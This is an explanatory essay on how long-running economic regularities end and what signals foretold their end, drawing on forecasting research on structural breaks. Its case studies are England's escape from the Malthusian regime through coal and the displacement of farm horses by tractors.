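# When long-running economic regularities stopped holding and what foretold their end

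## What would it take to foresee the end of a long-running regularity?

An economic regularity is a relationship or trend in economic data that has held long enough for people to plan on it. For centuries before industrialization, gains in European wages disappeared as populations grew. French law valued an ounce of gold at fifteen and a half ounces of silver from 1803 until the 1870s, and under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates the United States sold gold to foreign governments at 35 dollars an ounce until 1971. Demand for draft horses held up for generations, and some commodity prices followed a trend for decades, before those patterns ended too.

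Economists call such an ending a structural break. Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with Breaks*, define it as a permanent change in the parameters of a model, the fixed numbers in its equations, such as how much spending rises when income rises by a dollar. More broadly, it is a lasting change in the process that generates a data series, so that the series' past no longer describes its future. If the price of grain doubles and stays there, rather than falling back a year after a bad harvest, its average has moved, which econometricians call a location shift. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, regard location shifts that a model leaves out as the worst source of systematic forecast failure.

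People can easily mistake a break in a regularity for bad luck. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, separates three kinds of surprise. The first is ordinary chance with known odds, as when a roulette player bets on red and gets black. The second comes from processes with "fat tails", which produce very large deviations now and then at unpredictable moments. In the third, the odds have changed without anyone noticing. During the financial crisis, investment managers complained of one event after another, each many standard deviations from the past average. Several draws that extreme, all in the same direction, are very unlikely from the old distribution. Hendry's explanation is that the distribution had moved and the managers were still measuring from its old average.

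### What a long record is worth

If a pattern has held for a hundred years and nobody knows why, its age is still some evidence of how long it will last. The usual starting point is a rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace, which *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains with an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is black after n white balls in a row is 1/(n+2). For the hundred-year pattern, the rule gives a 1/102 chance, or about one percent, of a break next year, and roughly even odds that the pattern lasts another century.

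Survival raises the estimate of the pattern's strength because a fragile pattern would probably have failed already. It doesn't change the strength itself, just as the urn never changed. Ord also shows that the estimate of remaining life can keep growing even when the true risk of failure is rising, as long as the risk rises no faster than a power of time and its scale is unknown. So a regularity can be wearing out while its lengthening record gives an observer good reason to expect it to last longer. The effect disappears only when the risk rises exponentially, as it does in human old age.

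The estimate is also very loose. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed that an observer who sees something at a random moment in its life has a 95 percent chance of arriving after its first fortieth and before its last, which puts its remaining life between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. For the journal *Nature*, 123 years old in 1993, this meant between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objects that such a calculation ignores what people know about the thing. A new play's run depends on when the first reviews appear, how long the producer will tolerate losses, and when the star tires of the part. A forecaster who used those time scales would do much better than one who knew only the opening date.

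Understanding the mechanism behind a regularity helps show what could end it. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), Haavelmo compared economic relationships to the link between a car's gas pedal and its top speed. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure that link very accurately and use it to hold any speed. But the measurements don't show how the engine works, and the link may fail at any time if some working part changes. Haavelmo said such a relation has little autonomy because it depends on many other relations holding at once. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a lot of autonomy because they still describe their part of the car when other parts change.

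A made-up example shows how a relation without autonomy can fit perfectly. Let the price of grain, p, depend on a harvest shortfall h and on the cost of freight c:

p = a·h + b·c

Suppose a price p depends on the harvest shortfall h and the freight cost c, with p = a·h + b·c. If freight costs happen to rise in step with shortfalls, so that c = k·h, then p = (a + b·k)·h fits the data just as well, and a forecaster could leave freight out. When a railway opens and freight costs stop following the harvest, the shorter formula fails at once, even though a and b haven't changed and no earlier observation would have contradicted it.

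A pattern's persistence depends on which changes have actually occurred, while its autonomy depends on what would happen under changes that have not. A pattern may last a century because it is robust or because nobody disturbed the conditions it depends on, and the length of the record doesn't show which. Knowing the mechanism at least gives an observer a list of conditions to watch, though people can be wrong about what those conditions are. Haavelmo promised no more than this, since he thought finding autonomous relations takes factual knowledge and intuition, and he called it an art.

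### Leading indicators, stocks and flows

A leading indicator is a measure that people could observe at the time and that changes before the regularity visibly fails. The term comes from the study of recessions. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes composite indicators meant to change direction six to nine months before the business cycle.

A warning sign counts only if people could have observed it at the time, which rules out many candidates. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch found in 1991 that the main US leading index predicted industrial production when they used the revised historical figures, but not when they used the figures available at each date. Recessions are also the easy case, because forecasters can calibrate an indicator on earlier ones, whereas a regularity that has never ended before has no earlier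 endings to calibrate on.

One kind of early sign comes from arithmetic, so it does not need a past example. A stock is the quantity that exists at a moment, such as all working horses. A flow is what enters or leaves over a period, such as the foals born in a year. Suppose a shipping company's barges last exactly ten years. Each year it buys ten more barges than the year before, and in year 10 it buys 140 and owns 950. To keep 950 barges indefinitely, it would need to buy 95 a year. In year 11 it cuts its purchases to 80 a year and keeps them there.

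| Year | Bought | Scrapped | Barges at year's end | Yearly purchases needed to sustain that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | 40 | 950 | 95 |
| 11 | 80 | 50 | 980 | 98 |
| 12 | 80 | 60 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 13 | 80 | 70 | 1,010 | 101 |
| 14 | 80 | 80 | 1,010 | 101 |
| 15 | 80 | 90 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 17 | 80 | 110 | 950 | 95 |
| 20 | 80 | 140 | 800 | 80 |

The fleet keeps growing for three years after purchases drop below replacement, because the barges being scrapped date from years when the company bought few. The number of barges reaches a new record in year 13 and doesn't fall below its year-10 level until year 18. But anyone who looks at the order book in year 11 can work out that the fleet is heading for 800 if orders stay at 80.

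Orders might recover in year 12, in which case the early sign would have been false. A flow of 80 points to a smaller fleet, not to the end of barges. The order book gives a direction and a rough timetable only for as long as the new flow lasts.

### Six conditions for forecasting a break

Castle and colleagues list six conditions that must hold before anyone can forecast a break. They illustrate the conditions with the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, because its physics is less open to dispute than most economic examples.

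1. The break is predictable, which means that its causes come before it by a useful margin. An undersea earthquake off the west coast of Sumatra set off the tsunami, and a release of tension where one plate of the earth's crust slides beneath another set off the earthquake.
2. Information relevant to the prediction exists. Here the earthquake and the wave part company. Castle and colleagues judge that there was no relevant information for predicting the earthquake at the time. Once the wave was moving, instruments of a type already at work in the Pacific could have picked it up.
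3. The information is available in time. The Indian Ocean had no such instruments in 2004. A satellite did measure the wave about two hours after it started, but nobody analyzed the data until days later. Other researchers have since shown that the stress in the fault zone was measurable, which was no use to anyone in 2004.
4. The forecasting model includes the information. Given a tsunami's location, starting time, speed and force, the models for the Pacific can calculate where and when it will strike.
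5. Forecasters have a workable way to select the right model. Physical theory now settles this for tsunamis. A few centuries ago it could not have.
6. The forecast is accurate enough to use, and its margin of error is known. Arrival times fall within fairly small intervals, with some variation from the shape of the seabed and the shore.

Whether a break is predictable depends on who is looking and what equipment they have. In October 1769, a Maori on the coast of New Zealand had no way to predict Captain Cook's arrival. Castle and colleagues point out that an observer on the Moon with a good telescope could have predicted it, unless clouds hid the ship or it struck a submerged rock and sank before arriving.

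Economics meets these conditions poorly. Some causes of the 2007–2009 financial crisis were visible beforehand, including risky mortgage lending and heavy borrowing by banks. Others, such as the very large loans that banks kept off their balance sheets, became known only later. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers also depended on a decision by officials who had arranged a rescue for Bear Stearns, a similar bank, a few months earlier. Condition 4 is a persistent problem in economics, and economists disagree about condition 5.

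Unlike waves, people also react to forecasts. If a trusted forecaster warns of a break, governments and firms may act to prevent it, and the forecast then looks wrong. Castle and colleagues compare this to a driver who has the brakes repaired and soon afterwards makes a successful emergency stop. The driver has no reason to complain to the garage that there was no accident. Reactions can also help cause a break. Holders of a currency who expect its fixed price to fail will sell it, and their selling may make it fail.

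### Normal forces and break drivers

Breaks are hard to foresee largely because their causes can lie outside the variables that economists ordinarily use to explain a series. Castle and colleagues distinguish information about these normal forces from information about what they call break drivers, which may come from law, politics, war, technology, financial innovation or even geology. In their example, prices, incomes and the interest forgone by holding money explained well how much money people in Britain chose to hold, until the Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on checking accounts. Holding money then cost people much less, and they wanted a different amount of it at the same prices and incomes.

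In simplified notation, the expected value of the series is

h₀(normal forces) + h₁(break drivers)

The second term is zero in ordinary times and jumps when a driver acts, so a long run of good data can be of little help. A century of observations may give a very precise estimate of h₀ but no information about h₁, which was zero throughout. Castle and colleagues simulated a series that an outside variable does not affect for 94 periods and then starts to push up. Every forecasting method that a real forecaster could have used missed the first jump, by about four times the normal size of an error. Even a method with the right variable already in its equation missed it, because the variable's measured effect had been close to zero in all the earlier data.

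The events that can end a long-running regularity are not rare. Hendry lists 55 major events in British and world history, from policy changes to medical advances, many of which nobody anticipated and many of which people had thought impossible.

The line between the two sets is not always sharp, as Castle and colleagues concede. If a bank's assets exceed its debts by five percent, a fall in asset values slightly larger than that makes it bankrupt, though the fall may not be much larger than others it has survived. In this case a normal force crosses a threshold without any outside event. Such breaks are more promising for a forecaster, since anyone with access to accurate accounts can watch the distance to the threshold shrink.

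The record of forecasting breaks in general is poor. Castle and colleagues report "no positive and clear-cut economic examples" of a break forecast before it occurred. They find leading indicators "elusive when needed" and conclude that nobody yet knows whether the information available beforehand is enough to forecast a break. Two of these three researchers have since worked on recognizing a break quickly once it has begun. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) can often correct a forecast after one or two large misses, using the method in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, but they describe the shocks behind Britain's 2021–2022 inflation as "essentially unpredictable".

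This verdict applies most directly to forecasts of the next month or quarter, where a forecast that misses the date has failed. A pattern that takes twenty years to break down allows a weaker but still useful kind of foresight, in which people can tell that something holding the pattern in place has gone but can't say when the pattern will end. To find out whether anyone has had even that much foresight, we need to ask three questions about each historical case. What held the pattern in place? Did a break driver from outside end it, or a normal force that reached its limit? And what could people have seen at the time in the figures they had?

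## How did the Malthusian regime end, and did anyone see it coming?

A day's pay for an English laborer bought about as much in 1630 as it had in 1300. In between, its value more than doubled and then fell back. Economists call this a Malthusian regime, in which population growth cancels gains in income, so wages return to a subsistence level. It is named after Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who set out the argument in his *Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, when the pattern was already breaking down in England.

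### Why wages kept falling back

The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, builds the Malthusian model from three assumptions: birth rates rise with living standards, death rates fall as living standards rise, and living standards fall as the population grows. At some level of income, births equal deaths. When income is above that level, the population grows and pushes it back down, and when income is below it, the population shrinks and income rises again.

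In this model, "subsistence" means the income at which births equal deaths, which can be well above starvation. England's population was stable around 1400, when a farm laborer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat, and again around 1650, when it bought about nine. Two pounds a day would have kept the laborer alive and fit for work. Subsistence income depends on what governs births and deaths, and technology has no effect on it. Late marriage and disease raise it. Better hygiene lowers it, because more people survive at any given income and crowd the land.

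Crowding matters because land is fixed. Clark imagines a farmer alone on fifty acres, who does best by letting cattle or sheep fend for themselves. A second worker makes it possible to keep milk cows. With more workers the farm can grow grain, and with still more it can grow vegetables, hoed and manured by hand. Output rises each time, but each extra worker adds less than the one before. A better plow raises income for a while, but the population then grows until wages return to their old level.

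The long-run population figures fit this account. Clark estimates that women before 1800 had on average 2.005 children who survived to adulthood, barely more than the two needed to replace their parents. England's population grew from about 5.8 million around 1300 to 8.7 million around 1800, which implies 2.049 surviving children per woman.

### A plague that kills a third of the population

The economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, write the wage as

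W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α

Here W is the real wage, what a day's pay will buy. A is productivity, the output the economy gets from given amounts of land and labor. Z is land, L is the number of workers, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how steeply the wage falls as more workers share the land. They estimate α at 0.70 for England before industrialization.

If a plague kills a third of the workers, land per worker rises by half and the wage rises by about 33 percent (1.5^0.70 ≈ 1.33). Total output falls by only 11 percent, because each survivor has more land to work with.

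How fast the wage returns depends on how strongly population growth responds to income. Bouscasse and colleagues call this response γ, and the higher of their two estimates is 0.09, which means that a doubling of income adds about six percentage points to population growth per decade. With γ at 0.09 and α at 0.70, the population makes up about 6 percent of the remaining gap each decade, measured in logarithms. If the economy was in balance before the plague and nothing else happens, the recovery looks like this:

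| Years after the plague | Population (before = 100) | Real wage (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 133 |
| 50 | 75 | 123 |
| 100 | 81 | 116 |
| 200 | 90 | 108 |
| 300 | 94 | 104 |

Wages always return to subsistence in this model, but slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that half the gap closed in 115 years if the number of days people worked varied over time, and in 356 years if it did not. Earlier researchers had estimated 107 and 431 years. So several generations could enjoy high wages while the regime still held.

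The Black Death reached England in 1348, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it cut the population by 32 percent. Landlords tried to hold wages down, and in 1351 the Statute of Laborers capped them at their pre-plague level. The cap may have worked for a few years, but wages rose strongly in the 1360s. The estimate of 0.70 comes from comparing the rise in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s with the fall in population.

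England didn't follow the smooth path in the table, because plague returned every few decades. The population halved between 1300 and 1450, and real daily wages rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440. Under the equation above, halving the population would raise the wage by only about 62 percent. Part of the difference probably comes from shorter working years, which made labor scarcer still. On one disputed estimate of days worked, yearly income rose by only 70 percent over the same period. After 1450 the population recovered and wages fell for a century and a half.

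### Dating the change in England

In 1630, England had almost exactly the same combination of wages and population as in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of workers on the same land would have earned more. After that the pattern changed, and wages and population rose together. Bouscasse and colleagues turn this comparison into a method by taking logarithms of the wage equation:

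w = φ − α·l + a

The lowercase letters are logarithms, and φ is a constant that includes the land. Historians have long series for wages and population, α is estimated from the Black Death, and productivity, a, is calculated as the remainder. For instance, if the population rose by 10 percent and the wage didn't change, productivity must have risen by about 7 percent.

Bouscasse and colleagues use Clark's wage series for unskilled building workers. These workers' labor was traded more freely than that of peasants bound to a manor, so their pay is a better guide to what labor was worth. The fuller version of the model adds capital (buildings, tools and machines), plagues, and the response of population to income. They mainly find that productivity did not grow before 1600, grew by 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew by 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. The September 2024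 working paper gives 95 percent ranges of 1 to 4 percent for the middle period and 3 to 8 percent for the last.

Productivity growth of five percent per decade seems low for the Industrial Revolution. Bouscasse and colleagues get this figure because they attribute much of the growth in output to land becoming less important in production. Before industrialization, one percent more land would have raised output by about 0.54 percent. By 1860, it would have raised output by 0.29 percent. They infer this fall mainly from rents, which rose only modestly after 1760 even though labor and capital grew enormously. If land had stayed as important as before, rents should have soared. If the model holds the importance of land fixed, productivity growth after 1800 comes out at 16 percent per decade. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that whether the difference is called productivity or structural change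 depends on how detailed the model is.

That choice matters a great deal to the numbers, as the successive versions of the research show. Compare the June 2021 draft, slides from November 2022, the March 2023 draft and the published article:

| Version | First phase of growth | Second phase | Productivity in 1850 compared with 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 4% per decade, 1600–1810 | 18% per decade after 1810 | 440% higher |
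| November 2022 | 3% per decade from 1600 | 4% per decade from 1760 | not given |
| March 2023 | 3% per decade, 1600–1760 | 6% per decade, 1770–1860 | about 130% higher |
| Published 2025 | 2% per decade, 1600–1800 | 5% per decade, 1810–1860 | 95% higher |

The main model in the 2021 draft included only land and labor and held the importance of land constant, so productivity had to account for everything else. In 2021 the researchers concluded that the Industrial Revolution really was revolutionary. By 2025 they attributed much of the acceleration in output to the falling importance of land. Their 2021 estimate of the size of the break was more than three times their 2025 estimate, though the evidence was largely the same.

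The starting date of 1600 has been stable across versions, but it is uncertain. In the simplest form of the calculation, there is a 59 percent chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it began before 1680. The researchers assumed the 1810 date for the second acceleration rather than estimating it.

In *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*, the economist James Robinson (2023) describes the result as largely a confirmation of Clark, who places the change in the 1630s or 1640s. Robinson also asks whether it is an anachronism to assume a competitive labor market in medieval England. If employers could force wages below the value of a worker's output, wages are a distorted guide to productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues reply that a constant distortion would not affect their results, and that a slowly shrinking one would look like productivity growth but would probably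 be small. Their reply seems right for the broad pattern, but it is less reassuring for the period after 1600, because the growth they are trying to measure there is only 2 percent per decade.

Estimates of output have changed just as much. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per head in Britain rose by 87 percent between 1760 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts reduced this to 29 percent in 1985. In *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, the historian E. A. Wrigley (2003) concludes from this revision that Britain must already have been much richer in 1760 than people had thought, so the important changes must have started earlier.

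Nobody has settled what those changes were. Candidates from around 1600 include the sale of monastery land after the Reformation, the spread of printing and literacy, and the growth of overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. If the 1600 date is right, English growth began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and which some economists credit with starting that growth.

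### Why wages stood still while productivity grew

Real wages in England fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity had been growing for more than a century. In some wage series, the stagnation lasts a few decades into the nineteenth century. Economists call this stagnation Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who argued in 1845 that the gains of industry were going to the owners of capital.

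Bouscasse and colleagues explain it with population instead. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, an average of 10.4 percent per decade. In their model with capital, wages hold steady only if productivity grows α times as fast as the population, other things equal, where α is the importance of land. When α was 0.54, productivity had to grow by over 5 percent per decade to keep wages from falling at that average rate of population growth, but it was growing at 2 percent. Wages fell only slightly because the population grew more slowly than average before 1800. By 1860, α had fallen to 0.29, so the same population growth required productivity growth of less than 3 percent. Productivity was growing at 5 percent, so wages rose.

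Population and capital may both help explain why wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen, using different data and methods, also found that wages could not have stagnated without rapid population growth, but in his model slow investment and the difficulty of replacing workers with machines held wages back too. Clark adds that much of the first rise in wages, in the 1820s, came from lower taxes after Napoleon's defeat and from cheap imported food and raw materials.

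The same equations show why the old regime was losing its hold before wages showed it. In a Malthusian economy with steady productivity growth, wages settle at a level above subsistence, where population growth exactly uses up the gains. The formula for the logarithm of that level is

w̄ = μ / (α·γ) + constant

where μ is productivity growth per decade. With α at 0.49, its pre-industrial value when days worked vary, productivity growth of 3 percent per decade would eventually double the wage. Growth of 6 percent would raise it fourfold. With α at 0.22, the value for 1860 in the same version of the model, growth of 6 percent would raise it about eighteenfold. Before 1600 the wage toward which England was heading was about equal to the wage people actually earned. By 1860 it was more than five times as high.

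This ratio would have been an excellent leading indicator, but people at the time could not have calculated it, which takes six centuries of data, a statistical model and a computer.

Birth rates fell later, in the late nineteenth century, when the link between income and fertility reversed and higher incomes went with fewer children. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that education had become more valuable, which led parents to spend more on each child, and that wives had gained bargaining power. Once higher wages no longer produced more people, the mechanism that had pulled wages down was gone. But wages had been rising since the 1820s, and the eighteenfold increase in the formula above is calculated as if population kept responding to income as it did in 1860. The fall in births therefore made the escape permanent but did not start it, and as a sign that the regime was ending it would have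 come several decades late.

### Why the classical economists expected growth to stop

Adam Smith, Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the period, all ruled out a lasting rise in living standards for ordinary people. Their reasoning was sound given their assumptions. Production needed land, labor and capital, and of these only land was fixed in supply. Land also supplied nearly everything, including food, wool, leather, timber, and the wood and charcoal for smelting metals. Making more cloth required more sheep, which left less land for grain, and making more iron required more woodland. As the economy grew, people would have to farm worse land or farm the same land harder, and both wages and profits would fall.

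Smith expected a country to reach its "full complement of riches" and then stop growing. Ricardo wrote in 1817 that high wages would encourage population growth, which would soon return workers to their usual consumption. The lower returns on poorer land would then be permanent, he wrote, because of "the laws of nature". Malthus's example was China, where the poor lived on almost nothing despite impressive drainage and flood control and a very productive agriculture.

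Malthus and Ricardo accepted that techniques improved but regarded improvements as occasional and accidental, as they had been for most of history. Clark calls their assumption compelling in the circumstances. The famous inventions began to appear in the 1760s, but real wages did not rise from 1770 to 1817, and those of farm laborers in southern England fell, so even a perfect wage index would have supported Ricardo's theory in 1817.

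Smith also had a precedent in the Netherlands, which eighteenth-century England was following about a hundred years behind in most ways that can be measured. In Wrigley's comparison, about 34 percent of Dutch people lived in towns of at least 5,000 in 1700, while England reached 27.5 percent in 1800. Agriculture employed about 40 percent of Dutch workers in the 1670s and the same share of English workers in 1800. Dutch incomes may have been 30 to 40 percent higher than English ones in the later seventeenth century. Then Dutch growth stopped. During the eighteenth century the Dutch urban share fell to 29.5 percent, and England overtook the Netherlands in income per head, probably between 1750 and 1775.

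Smith saw this happening and used interest rates to measure it, because profits were hard to observe directly. Smith reasoned that interest rates fall as a country runs out of good investments. The Dutch government could borrow at 2 percent and the English government at 3, so Smith concluded that Holland was close to its limit and England was somewhat further away. This is the only sign discussed here that a leading economist of the time observed and used to forecast growth, and it pointed to the wrong outcome for England.

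Historians know of several other long periods of prosperity before industrialization, including ancient Greece and Rome, Song China and the Islamic golden age. The estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues are consistent with such periods. They imply that modest productivity growth can keep wages well above their old level for centuries, but that wages drift back once growth falters. A careful observer in 1776 who knew this record would have seen England as another such case.

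### Coal and the limits of land

Wrigley thinks historians have asked the wrong question about the Industrial Revolution. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, he asks why growth continued when all earlier experience suggested it would stop, rather than why it sped up, and his answer is coal.

Before industrialization, nearly all useful energy came from plants, which fed the people and animals that did the work and provided wood for heat. Plants capture less than half a percent of the sunlight that reaches them. Wrigley estimates that photosynthesis across the whole United Kingdom could have supplied at most the equivalent of 40 million tons of coal a year, much of which people could not have used. An economy that depended on this annual flow could produce only so much, whatever its laws or customs.

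Coal is a stock built up from hundreds of millions of years of plant growth. Wrigley cites an estimate that burning one ton of coal a year replaces the firewood grown on one hectare (about two and a half acres). British mines produced more than 20 million tons a year in the early nineteenth century. At that rate, replacing the coal with wood would have taken about 20 million hectares, most of the area of Great Britain.

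The change took three hundred years. Wrigley's figures on VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research, give annual energy use in England and Wales in petajoules:

| Decade | Coal | All sources | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–1570 | 7 | 65 | 11% |
| 1650–1659 | 39 | 117 | 33% |
| 1700–1709 | 84 | 169 | 50% |
| 1750–1759 | 141 | 231 | 61% |
| 1800–1809 | 409 | 517 | 79% |
| 1850–1859 | 1,689 | 1,835 | 92% |

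For a long time coal could replace wood only as a source of heat, and only where its impurities did no harm, as in boiling salt or heating houses. Smelting good iron with it took decades of trial and error. Moving things still required muscle, wind or water, so hay and oats for horses competed for land with food for people. The steam engine, which developed slowly from the early eighteenth century, turned heat into motion and removed that limit as well.

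Wrigley's account fits the estimates of land's falling importance after 1760, though the two are not fully independent, because Bouscasse and colleagues use Wrigley's work to interpret their result. The account doesn't explain why productivity began to grow around 1600, when coal was still a minor fuel. Wrigley doesn't claim that it does, and treats early English growth as the same kind as the Dutch. The weakest point is the claim that England would have stalled without coal. The main evidence is the Dutch case, but Dutch industries ran on peat, a fossil fuel that holds thousands of years of plant growth. Wrigley's answer is that the energy in peat is tiny compared with that in coal, so peat could only postpone the limit. This is plausible, but it means that an observer in 1700 had to know how much fuel was in the ground to tell a temporary escape from a lasting one.

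Coal and the steam engine were break drivers, as defined earlier, because the theory of the time explained wages by land, labor and capital and did not include either. They were unusual in that they acted gradually and visibly.

### What people could have measured

**Coal output** was the best sign, and people could see much of it. By the end of the seventeenth century, the coal trade down the east coast, mostly from the Tyne to London, took up about half the tonnage of the English merchant fleet. But the national totals in the table are modern reconstructions. Even with those totals, a reader in 1700 would have seen a country that burned a lot of coal to keep warm, because coal's significance depended on an engine that did not yet work well.

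**Urban growth.** People at the time could see London growing, but historians did not compile the figures that show how exceptional England was until the 1980s. In the later eighteenth century, England had 8 percent of Europe's population and about 70 percent of its urban growth. The Dutch had also already shown that a country could become highly urban and then stop growing.

**Workers leaving farming.** England had about as many farm workers in 1800 as in 1600, but they fed more than twice as many people. Britain held no census until 1801, so nobody could follow this trend as it happened. Contemporaries noticed people leaving the land, but many of them took it for a sign of decline. Oliver Goldsmith's 1770 poem *The Deserted Village* mourns a peasantry driven out by enclosure (the fencing of common land into private farms) and looks back to a time when every plot supported a family. The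 poem does not mention the higher output per farm worker that made the departures possible.

**Wages held up as the population rose.** Modern researchers rely on this sign, and Robinson calls it the key fact, because the simple Malthusian model fails once wages and population rise together. Nobody could have calculated it at the time, since it requires a wage series, a price index and population figures that go back several centuries. Gregory King, a government official, estimated income per head for 1695 at £7 16s. in England and £8 2s. 9d. in Holland, but an estimate for one year cannot show a trend.

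Wages were also flat from 1770 to 1817, which Wrigley points out was remarkable, though it looked like bad news. In the early nineteenth century the population was growing fast enough to double in just over forty years, a rate almost without precedent in Europe, and judging by past experience, living standards should have dropped sharply. To recognize flat wages as good news, an observer needed both theory and data to work out how far wages should have fallen. Malthus and Ricardo had the theory but lacked the long wage and population series that would have let them test it against the previous five centuries.

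According to Wrigley, about a generation after Ricardo, Karl Marx and others of his time recognized that output was rising rapidly and could be expected to keep rising, though they disagreed about who would benefit. Marx thought most workers would not benefit.

Castle and colleagues set six conditions for forecasting a break. The first held because the causes came long before the effect, with coal supplying half of England's energy more than a century before wages began their sustained rise. The information was scattered, and nobody assembled it in time. The forecasting model left it out, counting land, labor and capital but not energy from underground. Contemporaries also had no good way to choose a better model, since the existing one fitted both the Dutch experience and the wages of their own day. Accuracy would also have been hard to achieve, since even economists with all the records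 changed their estimate of the growth after 1810, within four years, from 18 percent per decade to 5 percent.

A lack of information was probably not the main reason economists failed to foresee the change. John Stuart Mill, the dominant economist of the mid-nineteenth century, wrote when coal supplied about nine-tenths of the country's energy. He was less pessimistic than Ricardo, but still argued that industry must eventually face diminishing returns because all its materials came from the land.

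## What did the horse market show before horse numbers fell?

In the 1920s, the American government published yearly figures on horse prices, births and numbers, and farm newspapers reprinted them, giving breeders the kind of data Malthus and Ricardo lacked. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, count 26.7 million horses and mules on American farms in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960, a fall that the economist Wassily Leontief later used as a warning for human workers. Signs of the decline appeared in the market years before the number of working horses fell, and many people read them correctly but still drew the wrong conclusion.

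### How horses survived canals and railways

A horse on a canal towpath can move about fifty times the load it can pull in a cart. When canals spread through England after 1750, cheap transport led merchants to ship much more, and horse numbers overall held steady or grew, though some people had expected the country to need far fewer horses.

Railways were a more serious rival. According to *A horse-drawn society?* (2008), an account of Victorian road transport, 29 coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, four a year later, and one two years after that. A leading coach owner called it "annihilation". Doncaster, an important staging town, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, after five years with a railway.

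But horses were still needed to carry passengers and goods to and from railway stations. The number of horses in British commercial passenger transport rose from 103,000 in 1851 to 464,000 in 1901. The number pulling freight rose from 161,000 to 702,000 over the same years, and reached 832,000 in 1911. In 1872 the London and South Western Railway paid £54 17s. for the type of horse that had cost it £44 10s. five years earlier. The coach owner George Sherman had predicted in April 1839 that the omnibuses and cabs then appearing on the streets would employ as many horses as ever.

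Railways lowered the value of horses' work along the trunk roads, where they were a substitute for horses, but raised it nearly everywhere else, where they were a complement. Horse transport in Britain did not peak until the early twentieth century, according to Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2008). London had an estimated 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, according to historians of the horse cited by the Victorian Web.

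The ratio of working animals to land on American farms was steady enough to plan on. The US Department of Agriculture's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) gives one working animal for every 23 acres of improved land in 1900, 1910 and 1920. As farmers brought new land into use, they needed more animals. By 1910 people had been wrongly predicting the end of the horse for about 150 years, so a sensible reader had good reason to discount the next prediction.

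### How the tractor took over the horse's work

Steam tractors had already failed to replace horses on farms. Engineers had built them since the 1870s, but they weighed more than 30,000 pounds, sank into wet soil and sometimes exploded. White, in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (2008), puts production in the 1890s at under 2,000 a year. The first gasoline tractors went on sale in 1902 and were not much lighter.

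Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first small tractor to sell well. By then a typical tractor weighed between 2,000 and 6,000 pounds and cost less than $1,000. In 1922 Ford cut the Fordson's price from $625 to $395. The Fordson plowed well, but farmers also had to weed between rows of corn and cotton several times a season, and the tractor sat too low to drive through a growing crop without ruining it.

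A 1922 study cited in Gross (2017), *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field work for common grains but only 38 percent of the work for row crops. On a corn farm, the remaining jobs still took four to six horses, and five or six horses could do all the farm's work. A corn farmer who bought a tractor would save almost nothing on horses, however cheap the tractor was. Because the jobs the tractor couldn't do determined how many horses the farm kept, a long series of improvements might free hardly any horses, and then one more could free the whole team.

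That improvement was nearly abandoned in 1921, when executives at International Harvester, a leading maker of farm machinery, voted to stop funding their project for an all-purpose tractor. The project survived only on special funding from the company's president. The company built 214 prototypes of the tractor, called the Farmall, in 1924 and began commercial production in 1925. The Farmall was high enough off the ground to pass over a growing crop, and it had a turning shaft that drove the implement behind it directly from the engine.

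Competitors copied the design, and further improvements let tractors do more of the horse's work. Allis-Chalmers introduced rubber tires in 1932, which let a tractor haul loads and travel between scattered fields. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had them. In 1934 International Harvester began selling a smaller model that could replace a farmer's only horse or mule.

Gross used serial numbers to count the tractors built by the four main manufacturers. Between 1925 and 1930 they made about 759,000 of the older type and 146,000 general-purpose ones. In the next ten years they made 167,000 of the older type and 816,000 general-purpose ones. The shift changed where tractors spread fastest. In the late 1920s they spread fastest in wheat counties, and how much corn a county grew made no difference. In the 1930s they spread fastest in corn counties. The pattern holds after Gross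 allows for farm size, local prices, credit conditions and New Deal relief. Olmstead and Rhode judge that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for anything.

### When did the number of horses peak?

Olmstead and Rhode report that the total number of horses and mules on farms peaked in 1918, but the number of working age, three years and over, did not peak until 1923, at 20.7 million. Animals born in the 1910s were still reaching working age after farmers had begun to breed fewer, just as the barge company's fleet in the earlier example kept growing after it cut its orders.

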